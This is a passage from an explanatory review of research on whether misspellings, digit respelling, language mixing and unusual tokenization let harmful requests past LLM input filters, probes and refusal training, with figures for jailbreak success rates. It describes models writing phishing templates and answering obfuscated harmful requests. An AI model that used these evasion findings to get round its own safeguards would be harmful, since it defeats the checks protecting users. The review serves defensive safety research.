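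A typo raises perplexity, so it makes a perplexity filter more likely to flag a message. But one typo usually raises perplexity far less than a string of gibberish does. Suppose a 50-token message has a perplexity of 20, and a typo replaces one token with two fragments, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If nothing else changes, the perplexity of the whole message rises to about 26. In a ten-token window that includes both fragments, it is about 69. An earlier study of machine-generated strings found that a threshold of around 1,000 worked best, and "Does pineaple go on pizza?" would probably stay well below that.

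Lowering the threshold would catch more misspellings, most of them harmless. Jain and colleagues set theirs just high enough to let through a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, and their filter still flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions when scoring whole messages and 9% when scoring windows. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that code, web addresses and mathematics can also set off such a filter, because their perplexity is naturally high. According to the report, the method would probably work only against text that people can't read, and people can read most misspelt requests.

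The filter also misses harmful requests in fluent prose. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested it on jailbreaks that use devices such as role play and hypothetical scenarios. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 trials, though these drew on only 100 prompts.

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a simpler test for unusual text, the average number of characters per token. Tokenizers split unfamiliar strings into short pieces, so heavily altered text has a low average. In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer split a 613-character passage into 128 tokens and the same passage in a simple cipher into 294, so the average fell from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1. With a threshold of 2.92 characters per token for this tokenizer, the test distinguished ordinary prompts from fully encoded ones with over 99% accuracy. The encoded prompts included some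 with digits in place of letters throughout.

A single typo is much harder to detect this way. If a 60-character message takes up 12 tokens and a typo adds two more, the average falls from 5 characters per token to 4.3, which is still well above the threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest checking a few tokens at a time to find altered passages within normal text. They didn't test ordinary typos, and this method could also flag rare names and technical terms, because tokenizers split those too.

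### Probes

A probe uses the main model's own hidden states, so it might be expected to benefit from whatever the model has understood. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

The vector w contains the weights, and b is a constant. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the probe flags the message. Many probes use only the hidden state at the last token of the user's message, because that state can contain information from everything before it.

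*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested whether ordinary typing errors affect such probes. When asked "What is the capital of Crance?", Llama 3.1 8B replied that the user probably meant France and that the capital was Paris. Yet its hidden state at the end of the question pointed 44° away from its hidden state for the correctly spelt question.

They then measured the effect systematically in 100 longer prompts, using typos that replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key. They chose typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so that any effect would come from the different token and not from an extra one. In three models, the typo rotated the hidden state at the misspelt token by an average of 43° to 56°, while the vector's length stayed about the same. Rotating a vector of length R by an angle θ moves its tip by 2R sin(θ/2), which here is 73% to 94% of the vector's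 length. Only the part of this movement along w changes a probe's score, but a movement this large can change the score substantially.

About ten tokens after the typo, its effect had fallen below 15% of its original size, because each later position starts from its own, correctly spelt token and the misspelt one is only a small part of the text that attention draws on. How far an error rotates the final hidden state therefore depends heavily on where the error is. A typo ten tokens before the end rotated it by 4.7°, while changing the question mark at the end to a slash rotated it by 26.4°. The final hidden states of two unrelated prompts differed by an average of 34.6°.

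To find out how much this matters in practice, David and colleagues trained a probe on 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets, about a third of them malicious. The malicious messages included harmful requests, scams, jailbreaks and attempts to smuggle instructions into a model's input. They then added small errors near the end of each test message, such as a typo in the last word, a wrong capital letter or a full stop in place of a question mark, changing an average of 3.3 characters per message.

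With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless messages caused a false alarm, the probe detected 97.4% of malicious messages in clean text and 85.4% with the errors. The number it missed rose from 26 to 146 in every 1,000. Moving the threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of harmless messages raised detection of the malicious messages with errors to 96.7%.

Each of these errors is common, but the researchers combined them as a stress test and placed them close to the position where the probe takes its reading. They don't claim that typical users make this particular set of mistakes.

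### Reading a few tokens later

Because the effect of a typo fades within a few tokens, a probe can avoid most of it by using a later hidden state. The user's message may end right after the typo, so David and colleagues added a fixed text of about 30 tokens and had the probe use the hidden state at the end of it. The system then discarded the added text and continued from the end of the user's message, so the model's answer was unaffected. After retraining with this method, the probe detected 99.3% of malicious messages in clean text and 98.7% of those with the errors. It missed about 14 in 1,000 malicious messages with errors, while the original probe missed 146. For a single request, the added text took less than four milliseconds to process.

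Retraining the original probe on messages with similar errors helped less, with the probe then detecting 93.8% of the malicious messages with errors. A more complex classifier at the same position was no better than the simple one. It lost 12.5 percentage points to the errors, compared with 12.0 for the simple one.

Another remedy is to combine the hidden states from many positions. The researchers tested this with the errors near the end and with a typo in every second word. The table shows how many percentage points each probe's detection rate fell, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

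| Hidden states the probe uses | Errors near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Whole message, all tokens weighted equally | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Whole message, learned weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Whole message, strongest signals only | 0.5 | 3.9 |

When all the errors are near the end, the rest of the message provides plenty of unaffected hidden states, and every method that uses the whole message works well. Errors in every second word leave no long stretch of clean text, and their effects add up. Two typos in a message shifted the later hidden states by up to twice as much as one. A probe that gives every token equal weight includes all the disturbed states, which probably explains why it lost 16.8 points. The two methods in the last rows can give more weight to the tokens that still provide a clear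 signal, but even they lost nearly 4 points. The researchers reported results for the added text only with errors near the end, so it's unclear how well it would work with errors throughout a message.

The rotation and its rapid decay appeared in three models, but the probe results come from a single layer of one model with 8 billion parameters. The detection rates also apply only to messages from the same datasets as the training examples. Unfamiliar material reduced this probe's detection rate much more than misspelling did. When David and colleagues left one dataset at a time out of training and tested the probe on it, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate averaged 38.9% across the seven datasets with both harmless and malicious messages, without any typos. Adding the fixed text raised this to 47.2%.

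*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for this weakness. Its probes were at least 98% accurate on messages similar to their training examples, but recognised between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections. A simple word-counting classifier did nearly as well on the familiar messages, which suggests that the probes had mainly learned typical words and phrasing. The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. The paper didn't test misspellings, but a probe that depends on particular words could have the same weakness as the 2019 spam filter, even when the model it monitors has recovered the intended word.

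A message that gets past the probe still has to get past the model's refusal training. David and colleagues had another model compare the answers to clean and misspelt versions of the same requests. In 294 comparisons involving malicious requests, typos changed whether the model refused or complied 27 times, and in 15 of those it became more willing to help. Typos therefore usually left the model's decision unchanged, whether or not the probe would have missed the request.

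### What "at least one filter" means

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report better results for filters in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They tested ten jailbreak techniques on seven models and found that nearly every technique could be detected by at least one of six filters. They argue that earlier studies overestimated the danger by testing models without filters.

The next table shows how the filters did on plainly worded harmful requests and on harmless requests about similar topics. The last column is for CodeChameleon, a technique that encodes a harmful request and presents it as a programming task, in this case for GPT-4o. It is much more elaborate than a misspelling, but both hide the words a filter might look for.

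| Filter | Plain harmful requests detected (%) | Harmless requests flagged (%) | CodeChameleon prompts detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77 | 5 | 10 |
| LlamaGuard | 96 | 6 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| InjecGuard | 47 | 6 | 100 |
| GradSafe | 97 | 12 | 0 |
| o3, a general model from OpenAI | 99 | 14 | 97 |

PromptGuard detected every attack in the table, but it also flagged every harmless request. A filter that blocks everything would meet the "at least one" criterion for any attack, so PromptGuard's detections are weak evidence that a usable filter would have worked. The case for filters also rests on o3, which caught most of the attacks but flagged about one in seven of the harmless requests and took around seven seconds to check a message and its answer.

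The finding does show that filters have different weaknesses. InjecGuard caught every CodeChameleon prompt but fewer than half of the plain harmful requests, while GradSafe, which examines how the main model's weights would change if it were trained to comply, did the reverse. Combining filters therefore makes sense, since one may easily catch a request that another misses, but chat system operators have to choose them without knowing which attack will come next. OpenAI's moderation service alone would have let through 90% of the CodeChameleon prompts, even though three of the other filters caught nearly all of them.

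Running several filters and blocking any message that at least one of them flags would also combine their false alarms. The five filters other than PromptGuard would together block between 14% and 43% of the harmless requests, depending on how often they flagged the same ones. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because Xin and colleagues chose harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as the history of bomb technology.

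None of the ten techniques was plain misspelling, so the study didn't measure how often any of the six filters would miss a request disguised only by misspelling. The results for o3 suggest that a capable general model can recognise harmful requests in many disguises, and such a model would probably understand "pineaple" as easily as the assistant does.

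## Why does refusal training not cover every spelling the model can read?

A message that gets past the input filter reaches a model that has its own refusal training. Models sometimes refuse a harmful request in standard spelling but answer the same request when it is misspelt, even though they can read "pineaple" as "pineapple".

### The mismatch hypothesis

Most later studies start from the explanation that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave in *Jailbroken*, which they called "mismatched generalization". Pre-training uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that also work on kinds of input it never learned to refuse.

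Suppose the developer of the cookery assistant drops the filter and trains the model to decline questions about pineapple, using thousands of correctly spelt examples. The model will probably decline a question about "pineaple" too, because the two spellings lead to similar hidden states. It may also be able to read "pynappel", because its training data included many phonetic misspellings from the web, but its refusal training did not require it to decline that version. If someone types "pnlpaep", the model may not recognise the fruit.

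If we ignore harmful answers to requests that the model misread, two factors determine how often it gives a harmful answer:

P(harmful answer) = P(understands) × P(does not refuse | understands)

A slight misspelling barely changes how often the model understands a request or how often it refuses one it understands, while a very heavy misspelling means it understands few requests. The hypothesis therefore predicts the most harmful answers in between, at spellings that the model can read but its refusal training doesn't cover. In an invented example, a model understands 99% of slightly misspelt requests and refuses 98% of those, so it gives harmful answers to about 2%. It understands 90% of more heavily misspelt requests but refuses only 60% of those, so it gives harmful answers to 36%. It understands just 10% of badly garbled requests and refuses none of those, so it gives harmful answers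 to 10%.

By the same reasoning, a model that is better at reading can be more vulnerable. Wei and colleagues found an extreme case with Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of 32 harmful requests, compared with 3% in plain English. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% in Base64, because it mostly couldn't understand the encoded text.

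Respelling had much less effect. GPT-4 answered three of the 32 requests when digits replaced some letters, and Claude v1.3 answered none. When the vowels were removed, GPT-4 answered five and Claude two. Both models refused more than 80% of the respelt requests, so their refusal training worked well beyond standard spelling.

These low rates don't refute the hypothesis, because OpenAI and Anthropic may have included such spellings in their safety training. Wei and colleagues couldn't see the training data and describe their evidence as indirect. If researchers infer what the training covered from what the model refuses, any result will fit the hypothesis. A model that had refusal training only in standard spelling but refused every misspelt harmful request it could read would be better evidence against it. The hypothesis would also be weakened if the requests that models failed to refuse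 were mostly ones they had misread, or if training on harmful requests in unusual forms left the gap unchanged.

### A test with Hindi and English

*Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025, revised 2026) reports the main test with phonetic misspellings. Aswal and Jaiswal took 460 harmful requests from three public collections, 20 for each of 23 categories, and prepared three versions of each. The first was in English and presented the request as a hypothetical scenario. The second mixed Hindi and English, both in Latin letters, as people often do in online messages. The third also misspelt sensitive words phonetically. The researchers gave every version to four models at six temperature settings.

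GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was harmful, which gives the attack success rate. It also judged whether the answers addressed the original request:

relevance rate = relevant answers / (relevant answers + irrelevant answers)

Refusals don't enter this formula, so a high rate means that the model usually understood the request when it did answer.

| Model | Success, English (%) | Success, mixed (%) | Success, mixed and misspelt (%) | Relevance, mixed and misspelt (%) |
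|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4 | 24.8 | 49.7 | 98.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9 | 34.3 | 62.8 | 94.6 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24.5 | 65.0 | 54.7 | 65.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.6 | 74.1 | 68.0 | 74.5 |

Only the step from the second version to the third comes close to isolating the effect of spelling. It roughly doubled the success rate in GPT-4o mini and Llama, and their answers remained almost entirely relevant. The mismatch hypothesis predicts this combination of good understanding and weak refusal.

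The same step lowered the success rate by 10 points in Gemma and 6 points in Mistral. Relevance also fell, from 89.4% to 65.0% in Gemma and from 94.0% to 74.5% in Mistral, so these models apparently could no longer read many of the requests. This fits the hypothesis too, which predicts fewer harmful answers once a model stops understanding the requests. But Mistral is a poor test of refusal because it gave harmful answers to two-thirds of the English requests.

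GPT-4o mini rated its own answers as well as the other models'. On samples from two of the conditions, its ratings agreed well with those of human annotators (intraclass correlations of 0.86 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). The text models all date from 2024, but mixed and misspelt prompts also raised the success rate in a newer image generator based on Gemini 3 Pro.

Misspelling made little difference when Aswal and Jaiswal added well-known kinds of jailbreak instruction, such as telling the model to play an immoral character. It changed attack success rates against GPT-4o mini and Llama by at most 3 percentage points, and no rate for the mixed or misspelt requests exceeded 22%. Both models had probably learned to refuse such instructions, whatever request came with them.

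OpenAI's moderation service, an input filter, flagged about 61% of the English requests but 7.39% (34 out of 460) of the misspelt Hindi-English versions. This compares the first version with the third, so the drop combines the effects of Hindi and misspelling.

Language mixing had a much smaller effect on a different filter, ShieldGemma, in *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of prompts for image generators. ShieldGemma flagged the English translation but passed the mixed-language version for only 2.13% of the prompts. This suggests that misspelling caused much of the fall in Aswal and Jaiswal's test, but the filters and prompts differed too much between the two studies to be sure.

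A perplexity filter would have been little help, because the misspelt harmful requests had a perplexity of about 420 and harmless requests in the same style had one of about 440. A threshold low enough to block the harmful requests would have blocked the harmless ones too.

### Tracing the failure through Llama 3

Aswal and Jaiswal then looked for the cause inside Llama 3 8B. They used integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each input token contributes to a chosen output. The method moves step by step from a neutral input to the real one and adds up each token's influence on the output along the way. They chose a refusal as the output, so a high score means the token pushed the model towards refusing.

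In Aswal and Jaiswal's main example, the sensitive words scored high in both the English version and the mixed version, where they kept their English spelling. In the misspelt version, the tokenizer split them into fragments with low scores. Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that the fragments do not trigger refusal and that the tokenizer is the root cause.

This is weak evidence for such a strong claim. The paper analysed only requests for which misspelling had often worked and language mixing had mostly failed, so the results can't show what usually happens. In the example, "discrimination" was translated into ordinary Hindi, not misspelt, and several neutral words also changed from English to Hindi in the same step. The paper lists "speech" among the words that lost influence, but that word kept its standard spelling, so its own fragmentation can't be the reason. The low scores might also be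 a result of the model's failure to refuse, since few input tokens will contribute much to a refusal that is already unlikely for some other reason.

Aswal and Jaiswal next trained probes at each layer to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in English, and applied them to the mixed and misspelt versions without retraining. On English text, the probes were about 99% accurate at every layer. On the misspelt versions, accuracy was about 50% at the input, which is no better than chance. It rose to about 99% in layers 7 to 17 and fell back to about 50% from layer 24 onwards.

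The early rise is consistent with the evidence that models rebuild words from fragments in their early layers. It also counts against the simplest form of the tokenizer explanation. Although the tokenizer had split the sensitive words into fragments, a few layers later the model represented the harmful requests in nearly the same way as their English versions, at least as far as the probe could detect. The failure to refuse must therefore depend on what happens after that.

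The later fall is harder to interpret, because a probe compares its score with a fixed threshold. If misspelling lowers every score by the same amount and all the requests fall below the threshold, the probe will classify them all as harmless and be right half the time, even though the harmful ones still score higher than the rest. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports a shift of this kind in languages that are rare on the web. A simple score derived from common languages still separated harmful from harmless requests, but the harmful ones scored lower than in the common languages. Information about harm may therefore survive in Llama's later layers in a form that the English probe misses. The fall could also come partly from the Hindi in the requests.

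Finally, Aswal and Jaiswal retrained the layers after layer 17 and left the earlier ones unchanged. The training minimised the sum of two quantities:

loss = average of (1 − cos(hₑ, hₘ)) + τ² KL(pₑ ‖ pₘ)

Here hₑ and hₘ are the average hidden states for the English and misspelt versions of a request, and the first term is averaged over the retrained layers. In the second term, pₑ and pₘ are the model's output probabilities for the two versions, and KL measures how far apart they are. The constant τ, set to 2, smooths the probabilities. The English version served as a fixed target, so the model learned to respond to a misspelt request as it already did to the English one, without any examples labelled as refusals.

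On 521 new requests, retraining cut the attack success rate from 46% to 22%, while relevance fell only from 94% to 91%. Unlike the hand-written set, these requests were converted by other models, which sometimes garbled words so that they no longer sounded like the originals. The relevance rate excludes refusals, so it can't show whether the retrained model also refused more harmless requests.

### Is the tokenizer the root cause?

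The retraining result is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. The tokenizer still split the misspelt words into the same fragments, but the success rate fell by more than half. Fragmentation may be necessary for the failure but can't be sufficient, because the outcome also depends on how the later layers have learned to respond.

In Llama, the model that Aswal and Jaiswal studied most closely, mixing languages raised the success rate by 28.5 points, and misspelling raised it by another 28.4. Mixing had this effect even though the sensitive words kept their English spelling. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, likewise found that mixing languages weakened refusal without any misspelling. On one set of requests, it raised the success rate from 36.6% to 68.7% for a 4-billion-parameter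 Phi model. It added about 10 points for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which had already answered about three-quarters of the requests in English.

The hypothetical framing probably contributed too. Aswal and Jaiswal also tried an older attack that combines many languages, and adding such framing raised its success rate by 11 to 16 points in all four models. All three versions of their main requests used the framing, so it doesn't explain the differences between them, but misspelling might have had less effect without it.

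Studies that keep the text unchanged and alter only the tokens provide better evidence about the tokenizer. Llama 3's tokenizer normally splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but its vocabulary also allows "peng" and "uin". In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) searched for alternative splits of harmful requests that made an answer more likely. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it fulfilled the request. On one collection, the average score rose from 0.023 to 0.275 for Llama 3, from 0.020 to 0.150 for Gemma 2, and from 0.015 to 0.214 for OLMo 2.

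The letters were identical, so the tokens alone must have caused the difference. This is the best evidence for a tokenizer explanation, although an ordinary chat user can't choose how the system splits a message. Geh and colleagues, however, blame training. In their view, developers teach models to refuse requests in the standard tokenization, and this training carries over only partly to other splits.

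### Changing the training but not the tokenizer

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, tested this on OLMo 2 7B with 200 harmful requests in plain English. The model gave no unsafe answers to the normal versions. When they randomly replaced eight characters in each request, it gave unsafe answers to 19.5%. These requests contained no Hindi, so altered spelling can weaken refusal on its own. They also kept the spelling intact and split the words into tokens at random, adding 21 to 40 tokens per request, which led to unsafe answers in 22.8% of attempts. Searching for the most damaging splits raised the rate to 40.0%.

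They then trained the model to respond to unusually split prompts as it did to the same prompts split normally. One version of the training used only harmless prompts, and another included harmful ones. Neither version contained misspellings or changed the tokenizer.

| Training | Unsafe answers, searched splits (%) | Unsafe answers, eight characters changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 40.0 | 19.5 |
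| Harmless prompts only | 31.5 | 26.5 |
| Harmless and harmful prompts | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Training that included harmful prompts nearly eliminated both problems. The model refused 6.8% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests in standard spelling, compared with 6.5% before, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything that sounded dangerous. The range of the training also mattered. When Wolf and colleagues trained the model on prompts with far fewer extra splits, it still gave unsafe answers to 16.5% of the requests with searched splits.

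Training on harmless prompts alone taught the model to read unusual splits more consistently, removing about three-quarters of the distance between the final hidden states for normal and unusual versions of harmful requests. But refusal hardly improved, and the model gave more unsafe answers to misspelt requests than before. A model that reads two versions of a request in much the same way therefore won't necessarily refuse both.

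A probe for refusal recognised every harmful request in its normal form, but only 31.7% of those with searched splits and 60.3% of those with random splits of similar depth. A second probe, which identified the topic of a request, did no worse on searched splits than on random ones, so the search had specifically weakened the refusal signal. Wolf and colleagues then took 80 requests that had received unsafe answers and added the refusal signal to the hidden states. The model refused 79% of them, which suggests that it could still refuse but the unusual tokens had not triggered the refusal.

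These results favour the training explanation over the claim that the tokenizer is the root cause. Misspellings are one source of unusual tokens, which can take a request outside the range covered by refusal training, but how far that range extends depends on the training. Misspelt words and unusually split ones also seem to cause similar difficulties, since practice with one protected the model against the other. However, the character changes were random, so the test doesn't show that the results would be as good for phonetic misspellings.

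A different tokenizer might still narrow the gap. Altıntaş and colleagues compared models under controlled conditions to isolate the effect of their tokenizers. A model with a byte-level tokenizer coped better with altered text in several languages than nine of the other models. They measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, so to test the tokenizer's role in safety, researchers would have to give such models the same refusal training and compare their answers to misspelt harmful requests.

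### A gap wider than spelling

Refusal can also fail when every word is correctly spelt, so fragmented words can't explain every failure. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) found that rewording harmful requests in the past tense was often enough to get answers from leading models of the time, including GPT-4o. The future tense worked less well, perhaps because the models treated questions about the past as harmless history.

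Aziz and colleagues found a similar gap between languages. Three models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages common on the web, but only 43.9% in six that are rare there, such as Yoruba and Khmer. Strengthening the models' internal signal of harm restored many of the refusals. Tokenizers often split text in the rarer languages into short pieces, so fragmentation may contribute to the gap, but these languages also have much less training text.

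Results with another kind of respelling fit the mismatch hypothesis less well. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested ten open models on English requests with digits in place of some letters. Refusals fell from 98.0% to 47.8%, but only 0.4% of the answers addressed the request. Nearly all the rest were off topic, even though models can often recover the meaning of such text when asked to. When the models engaged with a respelt request, they almost always refused it. For this kind of spelling, refusal seems to have covered about as much as the models could read without being asked to decode it.

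Bin Safi nevertheless argues that a training gap remains in models that read the respelt text well. The evidence is that these models refuse such text partly through a different internal mechanism. Removing the usual English refusal signal reversed only 12 of 41 refusals of respelt requests in Gemma 2 9B and none of 46 in Llama 3.2 3B. But before the removal, the two models refused almost nine in ten respelt requests, so the different mechanism had not made them much less safe.

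The hypothesis also needs correcting, because the wider ability comes partly from instruction training. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, only instruction-trained models answered fluently when text was split into single letters. The mismatch is therefore partly between two later stages of training, instruction training and refusal training, and the habit of answering carries over to odd text more readily than the habit of refusing. This could explain why extra practice on harmless prompts made Wolf and colleagues' model more likely to answer misspelt harmful ones.

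Developers no longer rely only on refusal training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained o3 to refuse but trained GPT-5 Thinking with a method that focuses on whether the answer is safe. Models mostly answer in standard spelling, so this method might depend less on how the user spells the request. The hypothesis would still apply if the model learned to judge its answers only in response to correctly spelt requests.

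## How often does a misspelt harmful request get a harmful answer?

Published results range from almost never to almost always. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, misspelt one word in a request for a fraudulent email, and three commercial models wrote the email in 77% to 99% of trials. Bin Safi replaced some letters with digits in 200 harmful requests, and only 0.4% of the answers from ten open models addressed the request at all. The two studies differed in their requests, models, degrees of misspelling and definitions of success.

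### One misspelt word

Schwarz asked DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o for a phishing email, which tricks people into revealing passwords or bank details, but misspelt "phishing". Schwarz sent each model the request 100 times, each time in a new conversation. The last column of the table counts answers that also included unrequested help for a scammer, such as advice on imitating a company's style.

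| Model | Understood (%) | Refused (%) | Wrote a template (%) | Volunteered extra help (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 0 | 77 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 2 | 97 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 0 | 99 | 2 |

The models understood the request despite the misspelling. But we can't tell from these figures whether the misspelling caused them to comply, because Schwarz reports no trials with "phishing" spelt correctly. Companies send imitation phishing emails to train their staff, so a model might well write a template for a correctly spelt request too. If GPT-4o did so 99% of the time, the misspelling had no effect, whereas a rate of 10% would mean it had a very large one.

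Another of Schwarz's tests suggests that these models complied easily. It changed the framing of sensitive requests instead of their spelling, for example by presenting them as part of an audit or a lesson, and the three models produced sensitive material in 89% to 98% of trials.

The appendix doesn't supply the missing comparison. For safety, Schwarz replaced the original prompt with one that asks only for an analysis of a suspicious message and forbids templates. This precaution is sensible, but other researchers can't use the published prompt to rerun the test with the spelling corrected.

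The 100 trials also provide little evidence about other requests, because they all used the same one. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 84% for DeepSeek's templates. This interval accounts for chance differences between DeepSeek's answers to that request, but not for the possibility of a very different result with another request or misspelling. It is unclear how carefully people checked the scoring. According to one passage, two reviewers labelled at least a fifth of the trials, but another describes the scoring as programmatic and gives no figure for agreement between reviewers.

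Schwarz concludes that misspellings get past keyword filters, which is true of a simple word list. However, the experiment had no separate filter, so it didn't measure how often a real filter would miss misspelt requests.

A second test used digits in place of letters, but the task was very different. Schwarz hid the altered text in the comments of a harmless computer program, which are notes that the computer ignores, and asked the models to analyse the program. All three models recognised the text in every trial, but none followed it or refused anything. Judging by the published description, the text asked for an explanation of some topic, so there may have been nothing to refuse.

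The analysis task alone could explain this result. In a third test, Schwarz encoded a harmless instruction in Base64 and presented the same encoded text either as a riddle or as code to analyse. The models went beyond decoding the text in 8% to 35% of trials with the riddle, but in none of the 300 trials with the code analysis. The difference between the two misspelling tests therefore isn't evidence that digits are safer than ordinary misspellings.

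### The same requests in six written forms

Bin Safi's study has a control, since the models also received every request in standard writing. The 200 requests come from AdvBench, a public collection from 2023, and each exists in six forms: English with and without digits, and Arabic and Hindi in both their own scripts and Latin letters. Arabic in Latin letters, called Arabizi, is common online and has no fixed spelling, while the Hindi version follows ITRANS, a scheme with fixed rules. Both change the letters and keep the words, though neither is a misspelling in the usual sense.

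The ten models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Another language model sorted their 12,000 answers into refusals, on-topic answers, off-topic answers and unusable text. In a sample of answers to the English requests, its labels matched a human annotator's 95.5% of the time on whether the answer engaged with the request, either by refusing it or by addressing it.

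| Form of the request | Refused (%) | Off topic (%) | On topic (%) | Unusable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 98.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| English with digits | 47.8 | 51.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Arabic script | 93.2 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| Arabizi | 25.4 | 64.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Hindi script | 92.5 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| ITRANS | 31.8 | 57.5 | 8.7 | 2.1 |

Rewriting the requests sharply reduced refusals in all three languages, but most of the requests that were no longer refused got off-topic answers. Rewriting English requests with digits even reduced the share of on-topic answers, from 2.0% to 0.4%.

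### What counts as success

An on-topic answer can still be harmless. The model that sorted the answers was told to ignore harmfulness, so a general warning about explosives would count as on topic. Bin Safi therefore had a second model check all 548 on-topic answers for specific content that someone could use to cause harm, and it found such content in 116. The next table shows the attack success rate under three definitions. The last column is an average calculated from the published results for each model.

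| Form of the request | Any answer except a refusal (%) | On-topic answer (%) | Specific harmful content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabizi | 74.6 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| ITRANS | 68.2 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| English with digits | 52.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

For English with digits, about 1,040 of the 2,000 answers were not refusals, but only 8 were on topic and only one contained specific harmful content. Counting every non-refusal as a success would put the attack's success rate at about 52%.

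The published figures also imply that rewriting slightly reduced the total amount of harmful content. Of the 116 harmful answers, about 50 were to rewritten requests and about 66 were to requests in standard writing. Some models did worse than average. Specific harmful content appeared in 4.0% of Gemma 3 27B's answers to Arabizi requests and in 4.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to ITRANS requests, which was the highest rate for any model with any kind of rewriting. The highest rate for standard writing was 5.0%.

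These rates may be too low, because Bin Safi stopped each answer after 96 tokens (perhaps 70 English words). An answer that began with generalities and became specific later would have counted as harmless. In a further test with five of the models and a limit of 256 tokens, 11 of 750 answers to rewritten requests (1.5%) contained specific harmful content. The longer limit therefore didn't reveal a large number of harmful answers, but a chat assistant's full answer can be much longer than 256 tokens.

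Schwarz's figures also depend on how success is defined. DeepSeek never refused the phishing request, so its attack success rate would be 100% if every non-refusal counted. It is 77% if the model has to write a template, and zero if it has to offer help that wasn't requested. None of these definitions shows that an email would have fooled anyone.

Some answers are hard to classify under any definition. In an example from David and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B flatly refused a question about breaking into a government building. When every second word had a typo, its answer began by declining to assist, then gave general information about the building's security. The researchers describe this as a failure of the model's safety training, but a judge checking for a refusal might count it as safe, as might one checking for usable instructions.

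The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave several safety-trained models 25 randomly altered versions of each harmful request, and success rates rose by up to about 11 to 21 percentage points. Rates over 25 attempts aren't comparable with rates for a single attempt.

### Could the models read the rewritten requests?

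An off-topic answer suggests that the model didn't understand the request, but it might have understood and changed the subject. Counting refusals as a sign of understanding doesn't solve this, because the aim is to find out whether models refuse requests they understand. Bin Safi therefore used tests of understanding in which the model had no chance to refuse.

In the main test, Bin Safi gave a model a rewritten request and four possible meanings in standard writing, labelled A to D. The wrong options were other harmful requests that shared as many words as possible with the right one. Bin Safi compared the probabilities the model gave to the four letters as its next token, rather than having it write an answer. Small models often favour one letter regardless of the question, so each of 50 requests appeared four times, with the right option in a different place each time. A model that guessed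 would score 25%.

Another check tested whether the models could handle the format by asking them to pick an exact copy of the text in front of them. If a model couldn't do this reliably, its score for rewritten text would mean little. Six of the 18 combinations of model and rewriting failed. Here are the results for the three models that passed with digits in English.

| Model | Identified the meaning (%) | Engaged with the request (%) |
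|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 79.5 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.0 | 22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.5 | 16 |

The gap was at least 22 percentage points in all 12 combinations that passed. The models could usually identify the meaning when asked to look for it, but they often failed to use it when given only the request.

Some of the high scores could come from matching letters. A word with two digits in it still looks more like its standard spelling than like other words, so a model might find the right option without understanding the sentence. For Arabizi and ITRANS, Bin Safi ruled out simple matching by giving the options in English translation. Scores fell to between 47.0% and 75.5%, still well above guessing. No such check exists for English with digits, so the evidence that models understand it is weaker.

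In another test, six models had to convert ITRANS back into Hindi script. Bin Safi reports that five of them scored above 97%, but this overstates their accuracy because it is the share of requests for which the conversion was at least half similar to the correct text, character by character. The average similarity for those five models ranged from 0.77 to 0.93.

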